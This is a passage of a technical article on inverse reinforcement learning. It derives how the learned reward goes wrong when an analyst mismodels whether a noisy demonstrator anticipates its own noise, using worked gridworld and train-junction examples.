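# Reward errors in inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator's anticipation of its own noise is mismodelled

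## How inverse reinforcement learning models a noisy demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function, a rule that scores what happens to the agent, and computes behaviour that earns a high score. Biologists have used it to understand animal behaviour, and engineers use it for tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application is a model of route choice fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips; recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

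Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how wants turn into actions, and people do not act perfectly on what they want. They take wrong turns, or feel differently from one day to the next. So the analyst (whoever fits the reward function) needs a model of how the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the analyst observes) errs or varies. Two such models are standard. They use the same formula for the noise but differ in whether the demonstrator takes account of its own future noise when it plans. An analyst who assumes the wrong one will learn a wrong reward, even from unlimited data.

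### Rewards, values and the softmax

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount rate γ, usually between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards.

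The Q-value of an action is what the agent expects from taking it now and then carrying on:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value the agent assigns to reaching s′. The models below differ only in V. For an agent that will choose perfectly from s′ onward, V(s′) is the Q-value of the best action in s′, and Q is the optimal Q-value, Q*.

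Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the inverse task roughly as follows. Somebody has computed a policy from an unknown reward function. The analyst sees the policy, may or may not know the transition probabilities and the discount rate, and tries to recover a reward as similar as possible to the true one. To do this, the analyst inverts the behavioural model, which is the assumed rule that leads from reward to policy.

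The simplest behavioural model makes the demonstrator optimal, and it breaks on contact with data. An optimal agent almost always has a single best action in each state and takes it every time. Rawat and Rust point out that real people in the same observed state do different things, which such a model cannot explain at all. The common repair is the softmax, also called the multinomial logit:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

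with the sum running over all actions a′ in s. Every action gets some probability and better actions get more. The inverse temperature β sets how much more: near zero the agent picks at random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. Only differences in Q matter, because the log odds of one action against another equal β times the difference in their Q-values. With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time.

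### Three ways to value the next state

The softmax still needs Q-values, and Q-values need a V. In the non-anticipating model, V is the maximum:

V(s) = max Q*(s, a)

In the literature, a Boltzmann-rational agent acts noisily at every step but plans as if all its later actions will be optimal.

In the soft-optimal model, V is a smoothed maximum, the log-sum-exp:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

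The Q-values that satisfy this recursion are called soft Q-values, and the model is known as maximum causal entropy. This agent does expect its later choices to be random and values that randomness.

The self-consistent Boltzmann model takes the plain average over what the agent will really do:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where π is the softmax of these same Q-values. The definition is circular on purpose, since the Q-values generate the noisy policy and the noisy policy generates the Q-values. Game theorists know the condition from the logit quantal response equilibrium of McKelvey and Palfrey, in which several noisy players respond to one another. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) puts the requirement, the Q-values behind the softmax must be the ones that the softmax itself induces. Here one agent meets that condition against its own later choices.

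Suppose a traveller has to change trains at a junction. Catching the connection is worth 1, and dawdling and missing it is worth 0. Nothing follows either outcome, so these rewards are also the Q-values. Let β = 1. The non-anticipating traveller values the junction at 1, the soft-optimal one at log(e + 1) = 1.313, and the self-consistent one at 0.731. Once there, all three catch the connection 73% of the time.

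The three models predict different behaviour one step earlier, when the traveller chooses at home between the route through the junction and a direct train worth a certain 0.9, with no discounting and no other costs. The non-anticipating traveller takes the junction route with probability 0.52, the soft-optimal traveller with probability 0.60, and the self-consistent traveller with probability 0.46. Only the self-consistent traveller is more likely to take the direct train. If an analyst watches the soft-optimal traveller but assumes the non-anticipating model, with β and the transitions fixed, the analyst can explain the higher probability of taking the junction route only by adjusting the reward.

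Varying the value of the second action at the junction shows how each rule behaves. The better action's value and β both stay at 1.

| Worth of the other action | Non-anticipating | Soft-optimal | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other action | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.693 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 1.000 | 1.018 | 0.928 |

The non-anticipating agent ignores an inferior action when it values a state. For the soft-optimal agent, an extra action always raises the state's value, however bad the action is. For the self-consistent agent, an inferior extra action always lowers the state's value, but a worse action doesn't always lower it more. The junction is worth less when the inferior action falls short of the better one by 1 than when it falls short by 4, because softmax noise makes large mistakes rare. With two actions and β = 1, the agent's expected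 loss from its own noise peaks at about 0.28, when the worse action falls short by about 1.28.

Because of this oddity, a task without a last step may have several self-consistent policies. Skalse and Abate note that the recursions for Q* and the soft Q-value are contraction maps, meaning that applying them repeatedly brings any two guesses closer together, so each has exactly one solution. The recursion that uses the weighted mean is not guaranteed to be a contraction in general. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, this problem does not arise, because one can work backwards from the end.

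### What the soft-optimal agent gains from its own noise

It is tempting to describe the soft-optimal agent as one that knows its own unreliability and therefore plays safe. The algebra doesn't support this. Under the softmax, π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where V is the log-sum-exp. Taking logs and rearranging gives, for every action,

V(s) = Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s)

Averaging both sides over the agent's own choices then gives

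V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + (1/β) H(π(s))

where H is the Shannon entropy of the choice, the average of −log π(a | s). The first term is just the self-consistent agent's formula. At the junction it comes to 0.731, so the soft-optimal traveller does book the full expected loss from missing trains. It then credits itself with an entropy bonus of 0.582, which more than repays the loss.

The entropy bonus always at least makes up for the value lost by sometimes choosing worse actions. The soft-optimal agent could always take the best action, which would earn the maximum value but no bonus, and the softmax policy gives a higher total than that. The surplus over the maximum equals −(1/β) times the log of the most likely action's probability, and is 0.313 at the junction. The error in the learned reward is built from this surplus.

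Skalse and Abate interpret entropy regularisation more favourably. They suggest that a boundedly rational agent is less likely to adopt a plan that is highly sensitive to mistakes, and say that entropy regularisation roughly captures this reasoning. Their example is a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections that one may miss. Entropy regularisation does sometimes have this effect. Between two places with the same number of options, the soft-optimal agent prefers the one where the worse option is less bad (1.313 against 1.018 in the table). But in the traveller's choice above, it is the most likely of the three agents to choose the risky connection. It prefers the direct route only if that route also offers choices. Adding a choice between two equally good carriages raises the direct route's value by log 2, from 0.9 to 1.593, and lowers the probability of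 taking the junction route to 0.43, even though the danger of missing the train is unchanged.

### Two readings of the bonus, and a third idea of noise

Maximum causal entropy models of human behaviour include a reward for randomness partly because entropy began as the analyst's way of choosing among policies. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the derivation. The analyst describes behaviour by features, such as distance driven or hills climbed, and looks for a policy whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's. Many policies match, so the analyst picks the one with the highest entropy, because it is the least committal. In the solution to this constrained problem, the multipliers that enforce the match are the weights of a reward function. The entropy is "causal" because each action's entropy depends only on what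 the agent knows when it acts. Using the entropy of whole trajectories instead would also credit the agent for the environment's unpredictability, and would push it towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

The same solution describes an agent that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))], with α = 1/β

If the model is taken literally, this agent has a preference for entropy and will give up reward to randomise. It is hard to believe that most people have such a preference, and Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why individuals should care about the entropy of their policy. They mention one justification, due to Matejka and McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about one's options. But that account covers only a single choice, and extending it to sequences of choices requires including the agent's changing beliefs in the state.

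Economists derived the same equations from a model in which the agent makes no errors. In dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent's reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a). The taste shock ε(a) makes the action more or less attractive in the current period. The agent sees the shocks before choosing and picks the best action, but the analyst never sees them. If the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale 1/β, then the agent's choices follow a softmax exactly from the analyst's point of view, and the expected value of the best option over the shocks is exactly the log-sum-exp.

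On this reading, the agent actually receives the bonus. The shocks average zero, but the agent takes an action more often when its shock is favourable, and the expected shock on a chosen action is −(1/β) log π(a | s). When the traveller catches the train, the shock adds 0.313 on average to a reward of 1. When the traveller lets it go, perhaps because an old friend is on the platform, the shock adds 1.313 on average to a reward of 0. Each choice therefore yields 1.313 on average when the traveller makes it, even though letting the train go looks like a lapse. A helper who made the traveller catch the train every time would do harm.

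Neither reading treats the noise as mistakes, although people often talk as if the model did. Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm model suboptimal actions as "random mistakes". That is a fair description of what the model can fit, since no demonstrated action has probability zero, but a poor one of how the modelled agent plans. Someone who foresees their own mistakes should count them as losses, as the self-consistent agent does. Neither standard model fits an ordinary person who knows they are fallible, because the non-anticipating model leaves out the foresight and the model with the entropy bonus turns the losses into gains.

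### Who uses which model

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the non-anticipating model to the field in 2007 with a Bayesian method that infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best one. The model is still widely used in theoretical work, but Gleave and Toyer remark that such Bayesian methods are difficult to scale and had, when they wrote, worked only in fairly simple environments.

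The soft-optimal model comes from Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method (2010) in machine learning and, in economics, from Rust's dynamic logit (1987), which extended McFadden's static discrete choice model to choices made over time. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, with descendants that learn rewards from pixels and for simulated robots. Recent work treats the soft-optimal model as the default. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) describe the standard procedure as maximising the likelihood of the observed actions under a softmax policy whose values obey the soft-optimal recursion, and they build their statistical theory on the same structure. Rawat and Rust also find in their survey that the two literatures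 have converged on this model.

The self-consistent model is rarer. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, use it for a simulated animal that forages at two boxes, where ambiguous colour cues indicate whether food is inside. They want to recover the animal's costs for travelling and for opening a box, and its mistaken beliefs about how often food appears. They use a softmax partly because their fitting procedure needs derivatives, which an optimal policy lacks because it jumps from one action to another. But they compute the Q-values under the softmax policy itself, "replacing the max with an average", and they describe the noise as a chance of choosing a worse action.

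Labels are an unreliable guide to which model a method uses. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes Ziebart's demonstrator as a Boltzmann-rational agent that maximises reward and causal entropy, which combines one model's name with the other's definition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) puts Ziebart's 2008 method under Boltzmann rationality and his 2010 method under causal entropy. It is safer to check how a method values the next state.

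In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use "naïve" and "sophisticated" to describe whether an agent anticipates changes in its preferences over time, though the terms could easily be taken to describe whether it anticipates its own noise. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, and the agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. From home, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent prefers to join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it prefers to go home. A naïve agent joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent foresees this change and never joins. Even the sophisticated agent does not anticipate the softmax noise added to its choices. With exponential discounting, both agents are equivalent to the optimal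 agent, and their noisy versions are equivalent to the non-anticipating model.

### What the right model recovers

Even with the right model, behaviour does not fully determine the reward, so one has to know how much ambiguity is normal before attributing errors to a wrong model. A softmax policy determines the differences between Q-values within a state, but not their common level. With |S| states and |A| actions, the policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, while a reward on state–action pairs has |S||A|, so one number per state remains undetermined.

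That missing number corresponds to potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Pick any function Φ of the state (zero at terminal states) and replace the reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every Q-value in state s then falls by Φ(s), so the differences between them don't change, and neither does the policy. If the junction has a potential of 5, the traveller gains 5 on arriving and loses 5 on leaving. This works for all three models because lowering every Q-value in a state by the same amount lowers the state's value by that amount, whether the value is the maximum, the log-sum-exp or the weighted mean of the Q-values.

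If the reward can depend on the next state, the policy leaves it undetermined in one more way. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. An agent that maximises expected reward will act the same whether the action gives rewards of 2 and 0 or 1 and 1 in those states. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that preserves its expectation for each state and action. They prove that a non-anticipating policy, with β given, determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and that a soft-optimal policy determines it up to the same transformations. The same is true of the self-consistent model, because the observed policy fixes the weights in its average and the rest of the argument still applies.

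Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues and Rawat and Rust both observe that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator with β = 1, the log of the observed policy is itself a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. At the junction, it assigns −0.313 to catching the train and −1.313 to missing it. Both values are below the true rewards of 1 and 0 by the same amount, which depends only on the state, so the difference between the actions is correct. Economists usually choose among the possible reward functions by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, such as zero for doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption still fits the data perfectly but can mispredict what people would do if circumstances changed. The behaviour does not determine the reward's overall scale either, since doubling the reward and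 halving β leaves the policy unchanged, and van der Laan and colleagues fix the temperature at 1.

Neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution causes problems if the analyst uses the recovered reward in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, and S′-redistribution doesn't change it at all, so every reward in the recovered family ranks all policies as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion for the standard models, and add that the guarantee no longer holds when the reward is used in an environment with different transitions.

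So an analyst with unlimited data and the right β, transition probabilities and model may learn a reward whose values look strange, but that reward will still identify the best route in that environment. If the analyst changes only the model, using the maximum where the demonstrator used the log-sum-exp or the reverse, the learned reward gains an extra term that in general no choice of Φ can absorb.

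## The exact error in the learned reward

The error in the learned reward has an exact formula when the analyst is wrong only about how the demonstrator values the next state. This assumes that the demonstrations are unlimited, that the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount rate and β, and that the reward may take any value for any state and action.

With unlimited demonstrations, the analyst can learn the policy in every state that the demonstrator keeps coming back to, because all three models give every action some probability and the demonstrator eventually tries them all. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the policy from how often each action follows each state, and these frequencies converge to the true probabilities. The policy stays unknown in states that the demonstrator can't reach. Skalse and colleagues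 prove that observing trajectories instead of the policy adds only ambiguity about the rewards of unreachable transitions.

Even with a wrong model of the demonstrator, the analyst always finds a reward that reproduces the observed choices exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy with no zero probabilities is the softmax of some Q-function, and that any Q-function corresponds to some reward. The mistake in the model therefore becomes an error in the reward.

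### Matching the choice probabilities

Let G be the rule the demonstrator uses to turn a state's Q-values into a value for the state, and let F be the rule the analyst assumes. Each may be the maximum, the log-sum-exp or the softmax-weighted average. The derivation relies only on the shift property that makes potential shaping work for all three: adding c to every Q-value in a state adds c to the state's value.

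Write Q for the demonstrator's own Q-values, and G(s) and F(s) for what the two rules give when applied to those Q-values in state s. Write R(s, a) for the true reward averaged over the possible next states. By definition,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[G(s′)]

The analyst needs a reward R̂ whose Q-values, Q̂, produce the same choice probabilities. Since β is the same on both sides and a softmax depends only on differences within a state, Q̂ must equal Q plus some number c(s) that is the same for every action in s. By the shift property, the analyst's rule then values state s′ at F(s′) + c(s′). The analyst's own recursion therefore reads

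Q(s, a) + c(s) = R̂(s, a) + γE[F(s′) + c(s′)]

Solving for R̂ and replacing Q(s, a) with the demonstrator's recursion gives

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[G(s′) − F(s′)] + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

The two terms in c are potential shaping, with Φ = −c. The analyst can choose c freely, and two choices are convenient. With c = 0, the error is a payment of G(s′) − F(s′) on arrival in the next state, discounted by one step. With c(s) = G(s) − F(s), the payments on arrival cancel, and what remains is

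**R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + G(s) − F(s)**

The two versions rank all policies the same way. The second is easier to read because it attaches the error to the state where the agent chooses.

The traveller from the previous section provides a check. The soft-optimal traveller values the junction at 1.313, but an analyst who assumes the non-anticipating model values it at 1 and so has to add a reward of 0.313 for being there. The assumed traveller then takes the junction route with probability 0.60, as the real one does.

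The argument also works for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but the values, the policy and the potential then depend on time as well as state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the potential-shaping result for soft-optimal demonstrators to that setting, and to continuous states and actions.

### Undecided states

The two standard models differ by the gap between the log-sum-exp and the maximum:

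h(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) − max Q(s, a) = −(1/β) log max π(a | s)

This is the surplus over the maximum from the previous section, and the formula holds for any softmax policy.

The learned reward is R + h(s) if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the analyst assumes the non-anticipating model, and R − h(s) if the demonstrator is non-anticipating and the analyst assumes the soft-optimal model. The first mistake adds reward in states where the demonstrator varies its actions, and the second removes reward in such states. h is close to zero where the demonstrator almost always takes the same action, 0.69/β where it chooses evenly between two actions, and 1.39/β where it chooses evenly among four.

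Since h is the same for every action in a state, the differences between the actions' immediate rewards within a state are correct in the learned reward, up to shaping. The error distorts comparisons between states, which affects decisions about where to go. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state, as analysts often do in gridworlds, doesn't rule out the error. If the true reward depends only on the state, so does R + h, and the wrong model still fits perfectly.

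Another route to h runs through two published formulas. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out every reward that explains a given policy under each standard model. In the notation used here, the rewards that fit under the soft-optimal model are

V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + (1/β) log π(a | s)

and those that fit under the non-anticipating model are

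V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + (1/β) log(π(a | s) / max π(a′ | s))

where V can be any function of the state. The soft-optimal formula goes back to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who show that each choice of V gives exactly one reward and that V is then the demonstrator's value function. Subtracting the first formula from the second, with the same V, leaves −(1/β) log max π(a′ | s), which is h. The subtraction doesn't depend on which model is true. Whatever produced the data, the non-anticipating fit exceeds the soft-optimal fit by h, and anyone who has one of the fits and the observed policy can compute the other without fitting again.

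Lazzati and Metelli use the formulas to choose a single reward for planning in new environments. They average all the rewards that fit, within a bounded set. Up to scale and a constant, the average is log π under the soft-optimal model and log(π / max π) under the non-anticipating one. At the junction, the non-anticipating average is 0 for catching the train and −1 for missing it, each 0.313 more than log π. They also bound the number of demonstrations needed to estimate either average. In their bounds, halving the permitted estimation error requires about four times as much data. More data won't reduce h, because h is a difference between the two exact averages.

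Economists interpret the noise in the soft-optimal model as taste shocks. On this reading, h is the expected value, shocks included, of whichever action turns out best, minus the highest expected value of any single action. It is the agent's gain from choosing after it learns its taste shocks instead of before.

The same choice between an expected maximum and a maximum of expectations arose in research on retirement. The confusingly named "option value" model compares retiring now with the maximum of the expected values of retiring at later dates, while the dynamic programming model uses the expected value of the maximum. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, compared both models' predictions with what employees did when their firm temporarily offered early retirement, and the dynamic programming model approximated behaviour no better. The parallel is loose, since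 the retirement models differ from the softmax models in other ways, but the result gives some reason to doubt that predictive accuracy will settle which model to use, even where the choice changes the inferred preferences.

### All six mismatches

The self-consistent model adds two more differences. The log-sum-exp exceeds the softmax-weighted average by the entropy of the choice divided by β. The maximum exceeds it by the expected regret:

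ρ(s) = max Q(s, a) − Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

This is what the agent expects to lose in that state by not always taking its best action. Substituting the differences into the general formula gives the learned reward for every wrong pairing. The last column shows the error at the junction when β = 1 and the actions are worth 1 and 0.

| Demonstrator | Model the analyst assumes | Learned reward | Error at the junction |
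|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | Non-anticipating | R + h | +0.313 |
| Non-anticipating | Soft-optimal | R − h | −0.313 |
| Soft-optimal | Self-consistent | R + H/β | +0.582 |
| Self-consistent | Soft-optimal | R − H/β | −0.582 |
| Non-anticipating | Self-consistent | R + ρ | +0.269 |
| Self-consistent | Non-anticipating | R − ρ | −0.269 |

The third row is a useful check on the algebra. The self-consistent model has no entropy bonus, so an analyst who assumes it must attribute the soft-optimal demonstrator's preference for entropy to the reward. The learned reward is R + H/β, which is the objective the demonstrator was maximising. However, the demonstrator gets its bonus by randomising, whereas the learned reward gives a fixed amount for being in a state where the demonstrator randomised. An agent trained on it can enter such a state, act quite predictably there and still receive that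 amount. The same is true of h.

In the last row, the self-consistent demonstrator avoids places where it expects to make costly mistakes. The analyst assumes an agent that doesn't foresee those mistakes, so the analyst can explain the avoidance only by assigning those places less reward. The reduction needed is exactly the expected loss. The three differences must also satisfy h = H/β − ρ, as they do at the junction, where 0.313 = 0.582 − 0.269.

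When two actions are equally good, h is at its maximum because the demonstrator is as undecided as it can be, but expected regret is zero because neither choice is a mistake. When one action is much worse than the other, h and expected regret are both close to zero. Expected regret is highest between these extremes, where it reaches 0.28/β with two actions and 0.60/β with four, both smaller than the corresponding maximum of h. Confusing the self-consistent and non-anticipating models therefore causes no error in states where all actions are equally good, which is where confusing the two standard models causes the most.

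### How much reward the error can cost

The likeliest of |A| actions has a probability of at least 1/|A|, so h lies between 0 and log|A|/β. This limits the damage from optimising the learned reward. Write J(π) for a policy's expected return under R, Ĵ(π) for its return under R + h, and m for log|A|/β. The error adds between 0 and m at each step, and the discounted steps sum to 1/(1 − γ), so

J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) + m/(1 − γ)

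for every policy. Let π* be the best policy under R, and π̂ the best under R + h. Then

J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂) + m/(1 − γ)

Optimising the learned reward in the same environment therefore loses at most log|A|/(β(1 − γ)) of true return. The same bound holds for R − h and for the other four rows of the table, since entropy divided by β and expected regret also lie between 0 and log|A|/β. Using the version of the error that is applied on arrival in a state multiplies the bound by γ, because the agent does not choose its starting state.

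An example shows that losses of this size can occur. An agent stands in a hall and chooses one of two rooms, where it stays forever. Every state has two actions, and we set β = 1 and γ = 0.9. In the free room, both actions give a reward of 0. In the strict room, one action gives 0.6 and the other gives −20. The strict room is better for any agent that can avoid the bad action, and a soft-optimal agent almost never takes that action. But the soft-optimal agent values the strict room at 6 and the free room at (log 2)/(1 − 0.9) = 6.93, entirely because it can choose freely between the actions there. It therefore goes to the free room 70% of the time.

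An analyst who assumes the non-anticipating model learns a reward of 0.69 per step in the free room and 0.6 in the strict room. An agent that optimises this learned reward always goes to the free room and gets no true reward, when it could have got 5.4 in the strict room, discounted to the time of the choice. The trained agent even does worse than the noisy demonstrator, which entered the strict room 30% of the time and got 1.63 on average. The general bound on the loss in this environment is 6.93, or 6.24 with the extra factor of γ, and the loss approaches 6.24 as the true reward per step in the strict room rises towards log 2.

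The bound is useful only if it is small relative to the rewards. With four actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 139, which guarantees nothing if the whole task is to reach a goal worth 10. The bound is therefore consistent with what *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes about behavioural models in general, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Confusing the two standard models can only add or remove h, but even a small h adds up over a long horizon.

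In a related result, Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best returns achievable under an estimated reward and under the reward it is meant to approximate differ by at most the largest gap between the two rewards, divided by 1 − γ. This bound also holds in a new environment. It doesn't make the learned reward safe there, because the analyst knows R + h only up to potential shaping, which can be arbitrarily large and is guaranteed to be harmless only in the original environment.

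Sometimes h is harmless. If it is the same in every state of a task that never ends, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. If the agent's actions don't affect its next state, h can't affect its decisions either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general test: an added term is potential shaping, for some potential Φ, if the term treated as a reward on its own gives no action an advantage under any policy. In a task that the agent can end, even a constant h usually fails this test, because an agent that collects 0.69 per step has a reason to delay the end.

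### A wrong β does not help

An analyst who doubts the noise model might try to repair the fit by adjusting β. Suppose that the true value is β and the analyst assumes b. To match the observed probabilities, the analyst's Q-values must be β/b times the demonstrator's, plus a number for each state. All three rules scale in the same way: multiplying the Q-values by β/b, while using b in place of β inside the rule, multiplies the state's value by β/b. Repeating the derivation for the soft-optimal demonstrator and the non-anticipating analyst gives

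R̂(s, a) = (β/b)(R(s, a) + h(s))

again up to potential shaping, with h computed from the true β. Assuming b = 2 instead of 1 in the two-room example halves the learned rewards, to 0.35 in the free room and 0.3 in the strict one. The free room still looks better, by the same proportion. The size of h relative to R depends on how noisy the demonstrator really is, and no assumption about the noise changes that.

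### Which direction is worse

The bound is the same for R + h and R − h, but the errors can lead to different behaviour. An analyst who optimises the learned reward will always do what the demonstrator did most often if they fitted the non-anticipating model, but may do something the demonstrator hardly ever did if they fitted the soft-optimal model.

Under the non-anticipating model, the reward log(π / max π), one of Lazzati and Metelli's two closed forms, explains the data. It is zero for the demonstrator's most likely action and negative for every other action, so an agent that always takes the most likely action gets zero reward at every step, which no policy can beat. Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so always taking the most likely action is optimal under every reward that fits the data.

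Under the soft-optimal model, the reward log π explains the data. This reward gives even the most likely action a penalty, −log max π, which is larger where the demonstrator was less decided. An optimiser therefore has an incentive to avoid undecided states, and may take an unlikely action now to avoid a series of them later. This is correct if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, because the entropy of undecided states attracts such a demonstrator and the penalties in log π correct for that attraction. In the two-room example, the correct soft-optimal fit sends the optimiser to the strict room, which is better even though the demonstrator chose it only 30% of the time.

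If the demonstrator is non-anticipating, the correction subtracts an entropy bonus that never affected its choices. Suppose the payments are swapped, so that both actions in the free room pay 0.6 and the good action in the strict room pays 0. A non-anticipating agent now correctly chooses the free room more than 99% of the time. An analyst who assumes the soft-optimal model credits the free room with 0.69 of entropy per step and concludes that its reward is 0.6 − 0.69 = −0.09. An agent that optimises the learned reward goes to the strict room and again loses 5.4, even though the demonstrator's most likely action was the best one in every state and its choice of the free room was the clearest in the data.

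When the data are soft-optimal and the learner uses the non-anticipating model, an agent that optimises the learned reward can choose a suboptimal action only where the demonstrator's most likely action was already suboptimal. Skalse and Abate note that this can happen, since an agent that maximises causal entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability. The learned reward represents the demonstrator's preference for keeping options open as a preference for particular states, but optimising it doesn't lead to behaviour that the demonstrator avoided.

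The direction matters only when the analyst optimises the learned reward outright. If the analyst plans with the same assumed model and the same β, in the same environment, either fit reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the swapped example, a soft-optimal agent adds 0.69 of entropy to the learned reward of −0.09 at each step, so it values the free room at 6 and goes there more than 99% of the time. Comparing its choices with the demonstrator's will therefore show no error.

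## Penalties on places near a hazard

The error h is largest where the demonstrator has several equally good actions and close to zero where a hazard leaves only one. It therefore raises the learned reward R + h more in safe places than in dangerous ones, so the demonstrator seems to dislike being near danger. A small gridworld shows how strong this apparent dislike is and what it depends on.

### The ledge and the field

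An agent can reach a goal along a ledge or through a field, each three cells long. Every cell offers two actions. On the ledge, one action moves the agent forward and the other takes it over the edge, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the task. In the field, both actions move the agent forward, but entering the field gives a reward of −1. All other rewards are zero, β is 1, and there is no discounting.

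An agent that never errs takes the ledge. The three noisy agents value the two routes as follows.

| Demonstrator | Value of the ledge | Value of the field | Probability of taking the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-anticipating | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Soft-optimal | 0.0001 | 1.08 | 75% |
| Self-consistent | −0.001 | −1 | 27% |

For the soft-optimal agent, a field cell is worth log 2 more than what follows it, because it offers two equally good ways to continue. Three field cells therefore add 3 log 2, and subtracting the entrance penalty of 1 leaves 3 log 2 − 1 = 1.08. A ledge cell adds only log(1 + exp(−10)), or about 0.00005.

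Suppose an analyst watches the soft-optimal demonstrator and assumes the non-anticipating model. Under that model, the log odds of the two routes equal the difference between their total rewards. The observed log odds are 1.08 in favour of the field, but the true total reward is 1 higher for the ledge, so the analyst has to raise the field's total reward by 2.08 relative to the ledge's. The formula R + h does this by adding 0.69 to each field cell and almost nothing to each ledge cell.

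An analyst who treats open ground as neutral would describe the same reward by subtracting 0.69 from all six cells. This leaves the comparison between the routes unchanged because every completed walk crosses three cells. The field cells then have no bonus, and each ledge cell has a penalty of 0.69 on top of the fall penalty already in the reward, although the demonstrator's true reward for standing on the ledge is zero. For this to be exact potential shaping, the penalty for a fall must also include the penalties for the ledge cells it skips, so falling from the first cell carries a penalty of 11.39 instead of 10.

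An agent that optimises the learned reward always takes the field and loses 1 for no benefit. It would accept a loss of up to 2.08 to do so. On a ledge of 100 cells, it would accept a loss of up to 69 to take an equally long way round. Even the noisy demonstrator steps off only about once in 22,000 cells, so it would lose only about 0.05 on average to falls along the whole ledge.

The demonstrator's choice looks more sensible under the economists' reading of the soft-optimal model. In the field, an agent with taste shocks can take whichever action currently has the better shock, which is worth log 2, or 0.69, per cell on average. On the ledge, the shock in favour of stepping off would have to exceed the other shock by more than 10 to change the agent's choice. The field is therefore better for this agent by 0.69 per cell. This benefit comes from being free to follow the shocks, so a robot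 without shocks gains nothing by going to the field.

The reverse mistake makes the ledge look attractive. A non-anticipating demonstrator walks the ledge 73% of the time, whereas a soft-optimal one with the same reward would walk it 25% of the time. An analyst who assumes the soft-optimal model therefore concludes that the demonstrator likes the ledge, by 0.69 per cell compared with the field. This does no harm in this gridworld, because the ledge is the better route. If entering the field instead gives a reward of 1 rather than −1, the field becomes the better route, and the demonstrator takes it 73% of the time. The analyst subtracts 2.08 for the field's three undecided cells and gives the field a total of −1.08, against zero for the ledge. An agent that optimises this inferred reward walks the ledge and earns 1 less than it would in the field.

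### A deeper drop leaves the penalty unchanged

It is natural to read the penalty of 0.69 as a fear of falling. If that were right, it should grow with the drop. But if a fall costs c, the penalty on a ledge cell, compared with a field cell, is

log 2 − log(1 + exp(−c))

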